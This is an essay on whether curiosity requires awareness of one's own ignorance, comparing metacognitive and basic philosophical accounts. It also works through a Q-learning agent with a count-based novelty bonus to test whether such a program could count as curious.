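# Does curiosity require knowing that one does not know? Metacognitive and basic accounts, and whether a simple learning agent can be curious

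## Two views of what curiosity requires

Curiosity is the motivation to find something out. It leads people to open letters and ask questions, and something that looks much like it leads animals to sniff, handle and explore unfamiliar things. Psychologists study curiosity as a driver of learning, and philosophers ask what kind of mental state it is, but neither group has settled on a definition. In *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) wrote that research is held back partly because there is no agreed line between what is and what is not curiosity. Part of the disagreement is about how much a creature must be able to think about itself, and in particular whether it must grasp, in some way, that there is something it does not know.

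In 1925, the psychologist J. F. Dashiell reported that a rat returned to its cage after twenty-four hours without food would first ignore the food lying in the open and explore the bedding, which had been changed while it was away. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel retells this in *Natural curiosity* (2023), where she defends the idea that animals desire knowledge. She takes the behaviour as a sign that immediate hunger cannot be all that drives a rat to explore.

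Most people would call the rat curious, but it is less clear what must be happening in its mind for that to be true. The rat may want to know what is in the bedding, in which case it is thinking about knowledge, and so about its own mind. Or perhaps it is enough for the rat to have a thought about the bedding, such as *what is here?*, which refers to neither the rat nor its knowledge. Or the rat may only have a strong urge to sniff and dig whenever a place smells unfamiliar. It could behave the same way in each case, so watching it for longer will not by itself show which description is true.

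The more demanding view, which is traditional in philosophy, holds that to be curious is to want to know something. Read plainly, this means that a curious creature must represent its own knowledge or lack of it. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends the analysis of curiosity as a desire to know. Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, gives a central role to awareness of ignorance, which he thinks does not motivate anyone by itself but can arouse a curiosity that does. Psychologists often write in the same terms. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, published in *Mind & Language*, notes that George Loewenstein's 1994 "information gap" theory attributes curiosity to "a discrepancy between what one knows and what one wishes to know", although the theory sounds as if it needs no self-reflection. The view also fits the way people talk. Someone halfway through a detective novel says "I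 want to know who did it", and stops being curious on finding out.

On the rival view, curiosity is a more basic state that moves a creature to investigate the world whether or not it can think about minds. Defenders of this view usually begin by arguing that some animals are curious but cannot represent knowledge, so curiosity cannot be a desire to know. Philosophers call this the argument from metacognition. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2024) presents the difficulty as a dilemma: definitions in terms of knowledge either make it hard to see how cats and rats could be curious, or commit us to a self-awareness in them for which we have no evidence. He still thinks the traditional definitions get something right. A defender of the basic view can answer the detective novel example by saying that the reader's words show how people describe curiosity,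 which may differ from what curiosity is.

Whether someone accepts the slogan "curiosity is a desire to know" does not settle which of these positions they hold. Nagel accepts it but denies that it requires reflection, because on her account an animal with no understanding of knowledge can still desire it. A person's position also depends on what mental capacities they think a creature needs in order to desire knowledge.

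The dispute is about episodes of curiosity, the active state that a person or a rat is in at a particular time. We also call people curious when we mean that they have an inquiring character, which can be true of them even while they are asleep. A rat need not have such a character to be curious in the first sense. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* gives the example of someone who remembers that a football match has just ended and at that moment feels curious about who won. In a looser sense, between the other two, the person may have been curious about the result all afternoon, which presumably means only that they were disposed to feel that way when something reminded them.

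### Thoughts about the world and thoughts about thoughts

Philosophers usually describe a mental state by separating its content, which is what the state is about, from the attitude the creature takes towards that content. The attitude shows in what the state leads the creature to do. If one farmer believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will and a third fears that it will, their mental states have the same content, but the farmers will behave differently. The content here is a proposition, which is something that is true or false.

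*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* compares accounts that largely agree about what kind of attitude curiosity is. It is something like desire, in that it moves the creature to act and finding out is rewarding. The accounts disagree about the content of that attitude. If a rat desires to know whether there is food in the bedding, the content of its desire is roughly *that I know whether there is food in the bedding*, which includes the idea of knowing. If the content is just *whether there is food in the bedding*, it is a question and does not include that idea.

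*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* takes all the accounts literally, as theories about the representations in a curious creature's mind. Read this way, the demanding view is committed to there being a symbol in the rat's brain that stands for knowing or learning. The symbol need not be conscious, and nobody supposes that it is a word, but it must exist and help produce the rat's exploration. Without this literal reading, the two sides would have very little to disagree about, since both could accept "the rat wants to know" as a figure of speech, like a gardener's remark that a plant "wants" more light.

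A first-order state is a state about the world, such as the rat's representation of food by the wall or of a strange smell. A metacognitive state is a state about cognition, usually the creature's own. An example is *I do not know where that smell comes from*.

"Metacognition" has a second use, and much of the argument about animals depends on conflating the two. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers complains that some animal researchers use the word both for processes that monitor and control other processes and for processes that represent mental states. Directing attention and holding a picture in memory are examples of control. Representing a memory *as a memory* is a further step. Suppose a person has to recall what was on a screen a minute ago. Afterwards she may say "I was trying to remember what had been on the screen", and her report mentions remembering. But Carruthers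 argues that the search itself could have been guided by the first-order question *what was on the screen?*, and an animal could carry out the same search with nothing to report.

Proust (2019) holds that creatures can reliably monitor their informational goals without representing their own mental states as mental states, and calls this "procedural" metacognition. Carruthers and Proust could therefore agree about everything a particular monkey can do and still disagree about whether to call it metacognitive. The claim that curiosity requires metacognition is strong if metacognition means representing mental states, but much weaker if it means monitoring how a search is going.

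The phrase "as a mental state" (or "as such") marks another distinction, the most important one for the question about curiosity. A car's fuel warning light comes on when the tank is nearly empty. Its function is to track the fuel level, but nothing in the car has any concept of fuel or of running out. A driver who sees the light and thinks "I'm nearly out of petrol" represents the same condition as such, that is, under the concept of being nearly out of petrol.

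The same contrast applies to ignorance. A brain might contain a signal that becomes active whenever the animal fails to recognise something, and so tracks one kind of not-knowing. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* holds that such a signal can *represent* ignorance, because carrying information about ignorance is part of its function. The animal would represent its ignorance directly, or *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"), without having a thought that contains the concept of not knowing. To represent its ignorance as ignorance, it would need that concept or something close to it. Ignorance can also have effects without being represented in either way. A man who does not know that a stair is missing falls because of his ignorance, but nothing in him need register that ignorance before he falls.

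So a rat may represent its own ignorance directly without representing it as ignorance. Requiring the rat to be aware of its ignorance is much more demanding than requiring it to have a signal that responds to its ignorance. Researchers dispute whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind as states of mind.

### What a state is for and what it represents

One short, appealing argument for the demanding view starts from the premise that curiosity goes away when a creature learns what it was curious about. Since knowledge satisfies curiosity, the argument goes, curiosity must be a desire for knowledge, so the creature must have knowledge in mind as its goal.

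*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* rejects the last step by comparing curiosity to hunger. Hunger functions to get an animal to take in nutrients, and taking them in makes the hunger go away. Yet a hungry animal need not represent nutrients, and people felt hunger long before anyone knew what nutrients were. The animal may simply aim to eat *that*, the thing in front of it, or may only have a motor urge to consume it. Carruthers makes the same point about fear, which tends to bring about safety because frightened animals run away, though they can do so without representing being safe.

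Thirst, which Nagel discusses, allows a finer division between signal, function and goal. Neurons in the forebrain measure changes in ion concentration, and this signal triggers thirst. The function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluid balance within a narrow range, while the animal's goal is to drink. In some diseases, the signal no longer serves this function, and the animal's thirst doesn't match what its body needs. Ion concentration and fluid balance both help explain thirst, but the animal doesn't have to represent either as its goal.

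If curiosity works like this, its function can be to gain knowledge even though the curious rat aims only to get its nose under the shavings. The comparison does not refute the demanding view, because it shows only that a state *can* serve knowledge without representing it. Some curious creatures clearly do represent knowing as their goal, such as a scholar who flies to another city because she wants to know what a manuscript says. The demanding view might still be right that only this is curiosity and that the rat has something else. But the short argument from satisfaction no longer supports that view, so its defenders need another reason to include knowledge in the content of curiosity.

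Nagel differs from the other two groups over what determines the object of a desire. She holds that surprise is the immediate signal in curiosity, but that curiosity is still a desire for knowledge, because creatures like us gain knowledge from surprising situations and the adaptive function of curiosity is to speed up that gain. In her view, this function helps determine what the desire is for. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* grants that curiosity aims at knowledge in this sense, but calls the sense "anodyne" and looks for the content of curiosity in what the creature represents. Some of the disagreement about whether animals desire knowledge comes from this difference about desire, and learning more about rats would not resolve that part.

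### Two meanings of "model-free"

The expression "model-free" turns up in two literatures that bear on curiosity. It means something different in each.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. A model-free learner has no model of its environment, so it can't predict what situation an action will produce. It stores an estimate of how much reward each action tends to lead to in each situation, and corrects these estimates as rewards come in. A model-based learner can predict the results of actions it has never tried and revise its estimates before acting. Nagel illustrates the difference with her drive home. On an ordinary evening, she changes lanes out of habit when she sees the exit sign. If the radio announces that the exit is closed, she consults a mental map and takes an earlier exit, perhaps for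 the first time. A driver with only habits would have to reach the closed exit several times before the habit weakened. Humans and rats learn in both ways.

Carruthers and David Williams also use "model-free" in *Model-free metacognition* (2022), where it means lacking a model of one's own mind. A creature has this kind of metacognition if something in it represents one of its own mental states, such as its failure to recognise an object, without the creature having even a crude account of how minds work. For instance, it need not have any idea that seeing a thing is a way of learning about it.

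An agent can be model-free in one of these senses and not in the other. A rat that plans its route through a maze with an internal map has a model of its environment but may have no model of its own mind. Nagel describes artificial agents with both a world-model and a "self-model" that tracks the kinds of situation in which the world-model fails. One could presumably also build a program that acts purely from stored habits but has a small model of its own reliability.

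The term "model-free" means different things in reinforcement learning and in discussions of metacognition. Model-free metacognition is representing a mental state of one's own, such as ignorance, without a model of one's mind. A pocket calculator has no model of its own mind, but it doesn't have model-free metacognition, because nothing in it represents a mental state. A program that is model-free in the reinforcement-learning sense may or may not have model-free metacognition. Nagel blurs the two senses in a footnote on Carruthers's phrase "model-free metacognition", explaining that model-free cognition is habitual and needs no representation of a goal, which is the reinforcement-learning sense. An animal that plans ahead, rather than acting from habit, could also represent its ignorance without a model of its mind.

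### Why the bar matters for machines

Adult humans count as curious on any of these accounts, since they plainly are curious and can think about their own ignorance. For machines, the choice of account can decide the matter, because an engineer can build exploration, a signal of unfamiliarity and a model of the self separately, and leave out any of them. One very simple case is a model-free reinforcement learning program that receives extra reward for reaching states it has seldom visited. Someone who holds the demanding view should look inside the program for a representation of its own ignorance, and give little weight to its exploration. The basic view requires less, but its versions disagree about whether curiosity requires a question or a signal of ignorance, and about how the creature must evaluate its possible actions.

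Neither view by itself settles whether a machine can be curious. A machine that models what it does and does not know would be a serious candidate even on the more demanding metacognitive view, while a machine that explores constantly could still lack what the basic view requires.

Some readers will doubt that a program can have any attitudes at all. Nagel follows the custom in reinforcement learning of ascribing mental states to artificial agents, and suggests that anyone who thinks only living things have mental states can treat the programs as useful models of a creature that has them. These readers can still ask what a program would need to contain to model curiosity, and the two views differ on that too.

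## A model-free learner with a novelty bonus, step by step

A program needs very little machinery to explore. The simple learner is a program that gets extra reward for entering states it has seldom visited. It keeps a table of numbers and a count of its visits to each state. It is small enough to describe completely, so we can check each account of curiosity against its parts.

### States, actions, rewards and values

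Reinforcement learning treats an agent's interaction with its environment as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a square of a maze, and takes an *action*, such as moving left. The environment then puts it in a new state and may give it a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which can be as simple as choosing at random.

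The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it takes the action. This can differ a lot from the action's immediate reward. Nagel gives the example of a chess move that wins nothing itself but makes checkmate possible two moves later, however the opponent plays.

The simple learner is *tabular*, which means that its estimates of these values form a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. It corrects the table by Q-learning, a classic model-free method in which Q(s, a) stands for the estimated value of taking action a in state s. Suppose that the learner does this, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then changes one entry:

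Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The "max" term is the highest value in the table for any action a′ the learner could take next. The bracket is an error, equal to the reward plus the best the new state seems to offer, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the learner corrects in each update, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

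What makes the simple learner explore is a novelty bonus, which it adds to r. On reaching a state s, it receives

β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times it has been in that state, including the current visit, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the first visit to a state brings 1, the fourth brings 0.5 and the hundredth brings 0.1.

The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, with N the number of observations. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that Q-learning with a bonus of this shape learns efficiently. The total reward it loses compared with acting optimally throughout grows with the square root of the number of steps (ignoring logarithmic factors), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action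 in each state, whereas the simple learner counts only states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Q-learning with a count-dependent bonus as one of the main developments in model-free exploration.

Because the update includes the best value available from the next state, a bonus also raises the value of the steps that led to it. Suppose a corridor ends at a junction, and the learner finds a new room beyond it. The next time the learner walks down the corridor, the value of that step rises because the junction now has a high-valued action. After enough trips, the learner will set off down the corridor as though it were heading for the room, although it stores only a value for each step.

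The last part to specify is the policy. On most steps the simple learner is *greedy*, meaning it takes the action with the highest value in its table. On a small share of steps it takes a random action.

### Two doors

Suppose the learner begins every trial facing two doors, A and B. Each leads to an empty room, and entering either room ends the trial. The novelty bonus is the learner's only reward. Let β be 1, the learning rate be 0.5, and every value start at 0. Because the trial ends there, a door's new value is halfway between its old value and the bonus.

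Suppose the learner has gone through door A 99 times and never through door B. Its last visit to room A brought a bonus of 1/√99, or about 0.10, and door A is worth about 0.10 in the table. Door B is still worth 0. A greedy learner chooses the door with the higher value, so it goes through door A for the hundredth time. It prefers the familiar door because of a bonus meant to encourage novelty.

This starting point arises naturally. On the first trial both doors are worth 0, so the learner picks one arbitrarily. If it picks A, the bonus raises A to 0.50, and from then on A is always worth more than 0. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, describe the same trap with two actions that bring rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy agent whose values start at zero repeats whichever action it tried first, even if that is the worse one, and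 a novelty bonus strengthens this preference. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a bonus added to the reward works retroactively. It can draw an agent back to a place where it has already received a bonus, but it cannot encourage a first visit.

The learner therefore first takes door B only by chance. If it acts at random on 2% of trials, it will take door B on about one trial in a hundred. After that first visit its behaviour changes immediately, because door B is now worth 0.50 and door A only 0.10. The table shows door B over its first five visits.

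| Visit to B | Bonus received | Value of B afterwards | Bonus the next visit would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The value of door B rises between the first and second visits, although the room has become less novel. It then falls, but stays above the bonus that the learner will actually get. This happens because the value is a weighted average of the starting value and past bonuses, so it lags behind the visit count. Door B had no attraction at all when the learner knew nothing about room B. And since door B is worth 0.50 after one visit and after five, its value alone doesn't show how familiar the room is.

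The lag lasts a long time. The values of both doors started at 0 and follow the same rule, so B's value changes with each visit just as A's did. Apart from its occasional random choices, the learner will keep going through door B until it has done so 99 times as well.

Larger programs have the same trouble. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents with novelty bonuses may identify the most novel state and stay there for a whole episode, because their policy does not change until the episode ends. Many such agents also relearn from stored experiences, which keep the bonuses they had when they were new. In a 40-by-40 grid with no outside reward, a bonus-driven agent covered the grid much faster than one moving at random, but more slowly than one that kept its bonuses up to date.

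The bonus is also an imperfect measure of how much is left to learn. The learner might learn everything about an empty room from one look, but it would keep receiving a bonus for dozens of visits. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared simulated agents that sought different internal rewards. Seeking novelty was the best way to spread visits evenly over an environment. Seeking information gain, a reward for how much each observation changes the agent's estimates, was better for learning accurately how the environment worked, with few exceptions. These agents had a model of their environment, so the comparison doesn't carry over directly to the simple learner, but it does show that seeking novel states can differ from seeking to learn.

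### Starting with high values

An easy way to get the learner through door B without waiting for chance is to start both doors at a value of 1, the largest bonus that any visit can bring. If the learner tries door A first, it receives 1 and the value of A stays at 1. A second visit lowers A's value to 0.85. Door B is still at 1, so a greedy learner goes through it on the third trial at the latest. From then on, whichever door the learner has used more often tends to have the lower value, and after a hundred trials the learner will have gone through each about fifty times.

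Researchers call this *optimistic initialisation*. The program is the same as before except for the starting values in the table. Door B attracts the learner because no experience has yet lowered its value. It would have the same value if the learner had gone through it many times and found a reward of 1 every time, provided the novelty bonus had become negligible by then.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats optimistic starting values as a kind of bonus for actions that the agent has not tried. For the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, this equivalence can be made exact because the first update erases the starting value. As Rashid and colleagues point out, the algorithm behaves as though its values had started at zero and it added a large bonus to every action with a count of zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the starting value fades over several visits,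 so the match is only approximate.

Optimistic values don't work well when a neural network replaces the table, because training the network on familiar states also changes its output for unfamiliar ones. Rashid and colleagues therefore added a bonus at the moment of choice, without changing the network's values. The bonus depends on how often the agent has taken each action, and in one version of their formula it is 1 / (count + 1). Door A would then score 0.10 + 0.01 and door B 0 + 1, so the agent would pick door B straight away.

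This use of the count is different because the agent consults it before acting. The simple learner starts its values at zero and uses its count only to calculate a reward after it arrives somewhere.

### Counting in large state spaces

A table and a counter work well in a world with a few rooms. In a video game, changing a single pixel makes a new state, so almost every state has a count of zero and gets the same bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which also goes up when the agent sees a similar state.

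They began with a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen image is, given the images so far. Call the probability of an image ρ before the model has learned from it, and ρ′ immediately afterwards. If the model worked by simple counting, ρ would be N/n, where N is the number of times the image has appeared among n images, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues required the same two equations to hold for any density model and solved them for N:

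N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an image has appeared twice among a hundred, a model that counts gives it a probability of 0.02 before its next appearance and 0.0297 after it, and the formula returns 2, the true count. If an image has never appeared but resembles some that have, the model might give it 0.005 and then 0.0149. Its pseudo-count is then about 0.5, so it counts as less new than an image that resembles nothing the agent has seen.

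In the game *Freeway*, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. Bellemare and colleagues tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side, an event that looked different each time because the cars had moved. The pseudo-count was close to zero at the first crossing and rose with further crossings, but stayed below that for the starting position, where the chicken had been far more often. The method therefore ranked the two events correctly, although both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts.

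They then used the pseudo-counts to calculate a bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where rewards are far apart and most earlier programs scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to consistently get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But Whitney and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Taiga and others, which found that no bonus method did better than occasional random actions over the whole suite of Atari games.

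Some later researchers obtained pseudo-counts from neural networks, as in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), and others grouped similar states and counted the groups. Wahab and colleagues replaced counts with the errors of several networks learning to match random targets. These errors tend to be large for actions the agent has not tried.

Unlike the simple learner, a density model registers how similar one state is to another, but it still doesn't predict what an action will lead to. Bellemare and colleagues stress this difference from a forward model, which represents how one state follows another.

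### What the simple learner contains and what it lacks

The simple learner has a table of values, a counter for each state and a reward signal that combines the bonus with any outside reward. It also has fixed rules for updating the table, raising the counts and choosing actions. In the two-door example, it stores only two values and three counts, one for the starting place and one for each room.

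The learner makes no predictions about what it will find. Its values are predictions in a sense, but only of future reward, and the bracket in the update measures how wrong they were. Even after a hundred visits, nothing in the program represents the fact that door B leads to an empty room. If someone swapped the two rooms overnight, the learner might receive a bonus of an unexpected size and would adjust one number, but it would have had no expectation about the room itself. Rewarding the learner for surprise at what was in the room would therefore require another part to predict the room's contents.

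The learner also cannot consider alternative answers to a question. A person standing at door B might wonder whether a staircase or a cupboard is behind it. The learner can compare going through door A with going through door B, but it cannot represent two things that might be behind the same door.

The learner also keeps no record of what it has failed to learn. The counter comes closest, and Jin and colleagues describe the bonus in their own algorithm as an indication of how certain the algorithm is about an action. But the simple learner's counter only records visits. After twenty visits, a room that still baffled a visitor would have the same count as one that became familiar on the first visit. A count of zero for room B can't affect the value of door B, because nothing in the program connects the door with the room until the learner has gone through it. Some programs don't create a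 counter for a state until the agent first reaches it, so before that visit their memory doesn't contain even a zero for room B.

The learner also adds the bonus to any outside reward before it updates the table, and afterwards it can't separate the two. A door might be worth 0.50 because the room behind it is new or because the room always has a little food in it. Whitney and colleagues avoided this mixing by training one policy on the outside reward and another on the bonus, but the simple learner has only one table for both.

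### Where the bonus comes from

A programmer can put the counter either in the environment or in the learner. In the usual picture of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a part of the environment called the *critic*, which evaluates how the agent is doing. The critic could keep the counts and send the learner a single number after each visit. The learner would then consist only of the table of values and the rules for using it. If the counter were part of the learner instead, the learner would calculate its own bonus after each visit.

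The learner would behave identically in both cases, because the same numbers would enter the same update. The cases differ in whose state the novelty signal belongs to. A teacher might keep a list of the library books a child has borrowed and give the child a sticker for each new one. The list tracks what is new to the child, but it belongs to the teacher, and the child may have learned only that certain shelves lead to stickers. If the child kept the list, the record would be the child's own, even if the borrowing and the stickers went on as before.

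An animal's reward signals arise in its own brain, so it would be odd to place the critic outside the animal. Some researchers therefore divide the learning system's environment into an external part, which is the world, and an internal part, which includes the critic. The organism then contains both the critic and the system that learns from it. On this view, a novelty signal can belong to the rat even though it comes from outside the part of its brain that learns values.

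Calling the bonus an "intrinsic" reward, as researchers often do, doesn't settle the matter. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude from an evolutionary perspective that intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals lie along a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. Nagel raises a more practical concern, that whatever gives out a count-based reward has to check a memory of past visits each time. She thinks surprise is a better guide for agents like us, partly because it needs no such check.

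The simple learner's counter is inside it, which makes the novelty signal its own. This gives a stronger case for calling the learner curious than an external counter would. The rule for choosing between the doors still uses only the table of values, so the count can affect the choice only through bonuses the learner has already received.

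## Curiosity as a desire to know, and the argument against it from animals

People want to know many things they are not curious about, so the slogan that curiosity is a desire to know needs some work before anyone can test it. Haziza begins with a simple formula, in which Q stands for a question:

S is curious Q if and only if S has a desire to know Q.

If Ann is curious who won the game, her curiosity is her desire to know who won, not a separate state that always accompanies it. Haziza takes "Bob is curious about dogs" to mean that Bob is curious about some question concerning dogs, such as why they bark. The formula uses "know Q" rather than "know the answer to Q" because some questions have no single answer. Someone who is curious where she can buy an Italian newspaper needs to know of a shop or two, not every shop in the world that sells one.

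Haziza supports the formula with two claims. The first is that curiosity is a desire. It moves people to act, varies in intensity, usually arises from a perceived lack, and is rewarding to satisfy. He can think of no state other than desire that has all these properties. Anger has several of them, but he thinks nothing counts as satisfying it. People do, however, speak of anger that only an apology will satisfy.

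Haziza also claims that knowledge, and only knowledge, satisfies curiosity. "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game" sounds incoherent. True belief isn't enough. A woman who believes, correctly and with good reason, that her lottery ticket lost can still say that she doesn't know whether it did and is curious to find out. Haziza concludes that curiosity, as a desire that only knowledge satisfies, is a desire to know.

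### Refining the formula

The simple formula faces three problems. Someone who urgently needs medicine wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, but she need not be curious about it. People can also want what they already have, so a man may want to go on knowing what he knows now without being curious about any of it. The philosopher Jane Friedman raises the third problem by imagining a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. You might be very curious about what is in the box and still not want to know.

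Haziza answers each problem by narrowing the kind of desire. Curiosity is *intrinsic*, meaning that the person wants the knowledge for its own sake, which rules out the pharmacy case. It is a desire to *come* to know, so wanting to keep one's knowledge doesn't count. It is also a *some-things-considered* desire, meaning that other desires can outweigh it. A dieter may say "I don't want chocolate" when he does want it but wants to lose weight more, and a person looking at the deadly box is in the same position. On the refined account, S is curious Q if and only if S has a some-things-considered intrinsic desire to come to know Q.

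The second change could make the account more demanding than the simple formula. Haziza describes coming to know as moving from ignorance to knowledge. If a curious creature must represent everything in that description, it must represent ignorance as well as knowledge.

### Being curious to do something

Haziza's most original argument is about sentences that philosophers had ignored, which describe someone as curious *to do* something, such as meet the new neighbours or try a chocolate panna cotta. "Bob is curious to meet the new neighbours, but he has no desire to meet them" sounds contradictory, which suggests that being curious to do something is a way of wanting to do it.

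But wanting to do something is not enough to make a person curious to do it. "I'm curious to meet the new neighbour" is an ordinary remark, whereas "I'm curious to go to sleep" is puzzling unless the speaker has a strange and memorable experience every time she sleeps, in which case there is something she could find out by sleeping. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting and goes to see it. If she wants to see it again a few days later because it gave her pleasure, she is no longer curious to see it. Haziza concludes that a person is curious to do something when, for some question, she wants to do it in order to know the answer.

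He adds evidence that the goal must be knowledge and not some weaker state. People can want to guess who won or to be sure about an answer, but "I'm curious to guess who won" sounds wrong. Someone can also be curious what Ann is doing without being curious to *see* what she is doing, but not without being curious to *know*.

These sentences are strong evidence against the view that curiosity is not any kind of desire. They are weaker evidence against theories on which curiosity is something like a desire but has no thought of knowledge in its content. Defenders of such theories can reply that the sentences, like the detective-novel reader's remark, show only how people describe curiosity. Haziza's examples are also mostly about adults, who already have the concept of knowledge. English speakers would presumably also say that Dashiell's rat was curious to sniff the new bedding. On Haziza's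 analysis, this means that the rat wanted to sniff it in order to know something, but "in order to" can describe either a purpose the rat had in mind or one that its sniffing served.

### Perceived gaps in psychology

Psychologists often assume without argument that curiosity is a desire to know. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019), for example, open their report of an experiment on curiosity about monetary prizes by glossing curiosity as "our desire to know". Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), which presents the most influential psychological theory, interprets curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Read plainly, this means that people must be aware of their ignorance to be curious. *The demand for and avoidance of information* later gives a less demanding formulation, in which curiosity is a desire to fill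 information gaps, and these gaps are specific unanswered questions that capture attention. A question could capture someone's attention without her thinking about what she knows.

Metcalfe, Schwartz and Eich (2020), in *Epistemic curiosity and the region of proximal learning*, defend the metacognitive view outright. They use "epistemic curiosity" to mean the search for a specific piece of knowledge for its own sake, and they propose that it is "metacognitively based". In their model, a person faced with a question first recalls whatever she can that bears on it. If she doesn't find the answer, she judges whether she knows enough to make it worth continuing. This judgement about her own knowledge drives her curiosity. If she feels she almost knows, she becomes more curious and pays more attention, and if she feels she has nothing to go on, she gives up or her mind wanders.

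Their best evidence comes from tip-of-the-tongue states, in which a person feels that a word or name is just out of reach. Participants in this state were roughly twice as likely to ask for the answer as participants who were not. This was true even when they had already given the correct answer, so feeling close to knowing seems to have made them curious whether or not they lacked the answer. In a survey, only 25% of people expected a tip-of-the-tongue state to increase their urge to find out, and 39% thought they would be most likely to look for an answer when they were sure they didn't know it.

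The experiments support the claim that feelings about one's own knowledge can raise curiosity in people. But everyone tested could report such feelings. The results would look the same if curiosity could also begin without those feelings, so they don't show that curiosity requires metacognition.

### Concept, lack and desire

A theory that defines curiosity in terms of knowledge might require a creature to have the concept of knowledge, to represent that it lacks an answer, or to want that lack removed. Writers on curiosity often assume that these requirements go together, but a creature can meet some without the others.

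Someone can have the concept of knowledge and still fail to notice her own ignorance. A tourist who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia understands what knowing is, but she doesn't represent herself as lacking an answer, so she has no reason to look for one. She can also notice her ignorance and not care. Haziza's example is the number of stairs in his university's humanities building. He is aware that he doesn't know it, but he would want to know only if his boss sent him to find out or somebody offered a prize.

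It is harder to say whether a creature can want its ignorance removed without having the concept of knowledge. If Proust is right about procedural metacognition, an animal without that concept could in some sense register that it lacks an answer and act to get one. Whether it would *want to know* depends on how much a creature must represent to want something.

Loewenstein's definition mentions a perceived gap and a feeling of deprivation, which correspond to the second and third demands respectively. Metcalfe and colleagues put most weight on the second, because their model centers on how a person judges her own knowledge. Haziza's formula mentions only the third. A creature might need the concept of knowledge to meet either demand, but showing this would take a further argument. Haziza denies that the creature needs the concept.

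### The argument from metacognition

The main objection to the desire-to-know account relies on all this being too much for some creatures. Friedman argues that if curiosity required beliefs about what we don't know and desires to know it, only creatures that can represent their own knowledge could be curious, whereas very simple creatures seem to be curious too. Her argument can be set out in steps:

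1. Some animals and infants are curious.
2. These creatures cannot represent knowledge.
3. A creature can desire something only if it can represent it.
4. So these creatures cannot desire to know anything (from 2 and 3).
5. So curiosity is not a desire to know (from 1 and 4).

The argument is valid. Because Haziza takes curiosity and the desire to know to be the same state, a single kind of creature that is curious but has no desire to know would refute him. The conclusion rules out only the claim that all curiosity is a desire to know, so a scholar's curiosity about a manuscript could still include a desire to know what it says.

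The first two premises are partly empirical. Experiments can show whether an animal will give something up for useless information, or whether it behaves differently when it lacks an answer, but researchers must also decide what would count as curiosity and what would count as representing knowledge. Both premises also have to be true of the same creatures, which makes the argument harder to defend. The case for curiosity is strong in monkeys, which will give something up for information about a coming reward even when they can't affect the reward, but some researchers think that monkeys can represent their own states of mind. Hardly anyone thinks that bees can, but it is also less clear that bees are curious. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, no known data suggest that the mechanisms behind the exploration of insects resemble those of mammals. Rats and pigeons may be the most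 useful cases, since they fall somewhere between monkeys and bees.

Haziza objects to how his opponents support the first premise. If we call cats and infants curious because people talk that way, then we should also accept that they have desires about their own minds. People say that a cat wants to look out of the window and that an infant wants to see what is under the bed, and looking and seeing are mental states. Carruthers points instead to behaviour that we would take as curiosity in a human, such as walking round a strange object and sniffing it. Haziza answers that we would also take it as a desire to know. Anyone who grants that the animal is curious but denies that it desires to know, because a desire to know needs more concepts, is assuming that curiosity needs fewer, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

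Haziza is right about ordinary speech, but his opponents have other evidence. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the value that primates place on new information depends on the same neural mechanisms as other rewards. This gives some reason to think that monkeys have a motivation of the same general kind as our curiosity, even before we settle whether they have a concept of knowledge.

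### Desiring what one cannot represent

How plausible the third premise is depends on what "represent" means. If it means having a concept of the thing, the premise is doubtful. A newborn baby seems to want warmth, and few people would insist that it has a concept of warmth. If "represent" only means having an internal state that tracks the thing, the third premise is much more plausible, but the second is less so. Many who think that animals are curious without representing knowledge as such also think that animals have signals that respond to their own ignorance. So the argument needs a sense of "represent" on which both premises are true.

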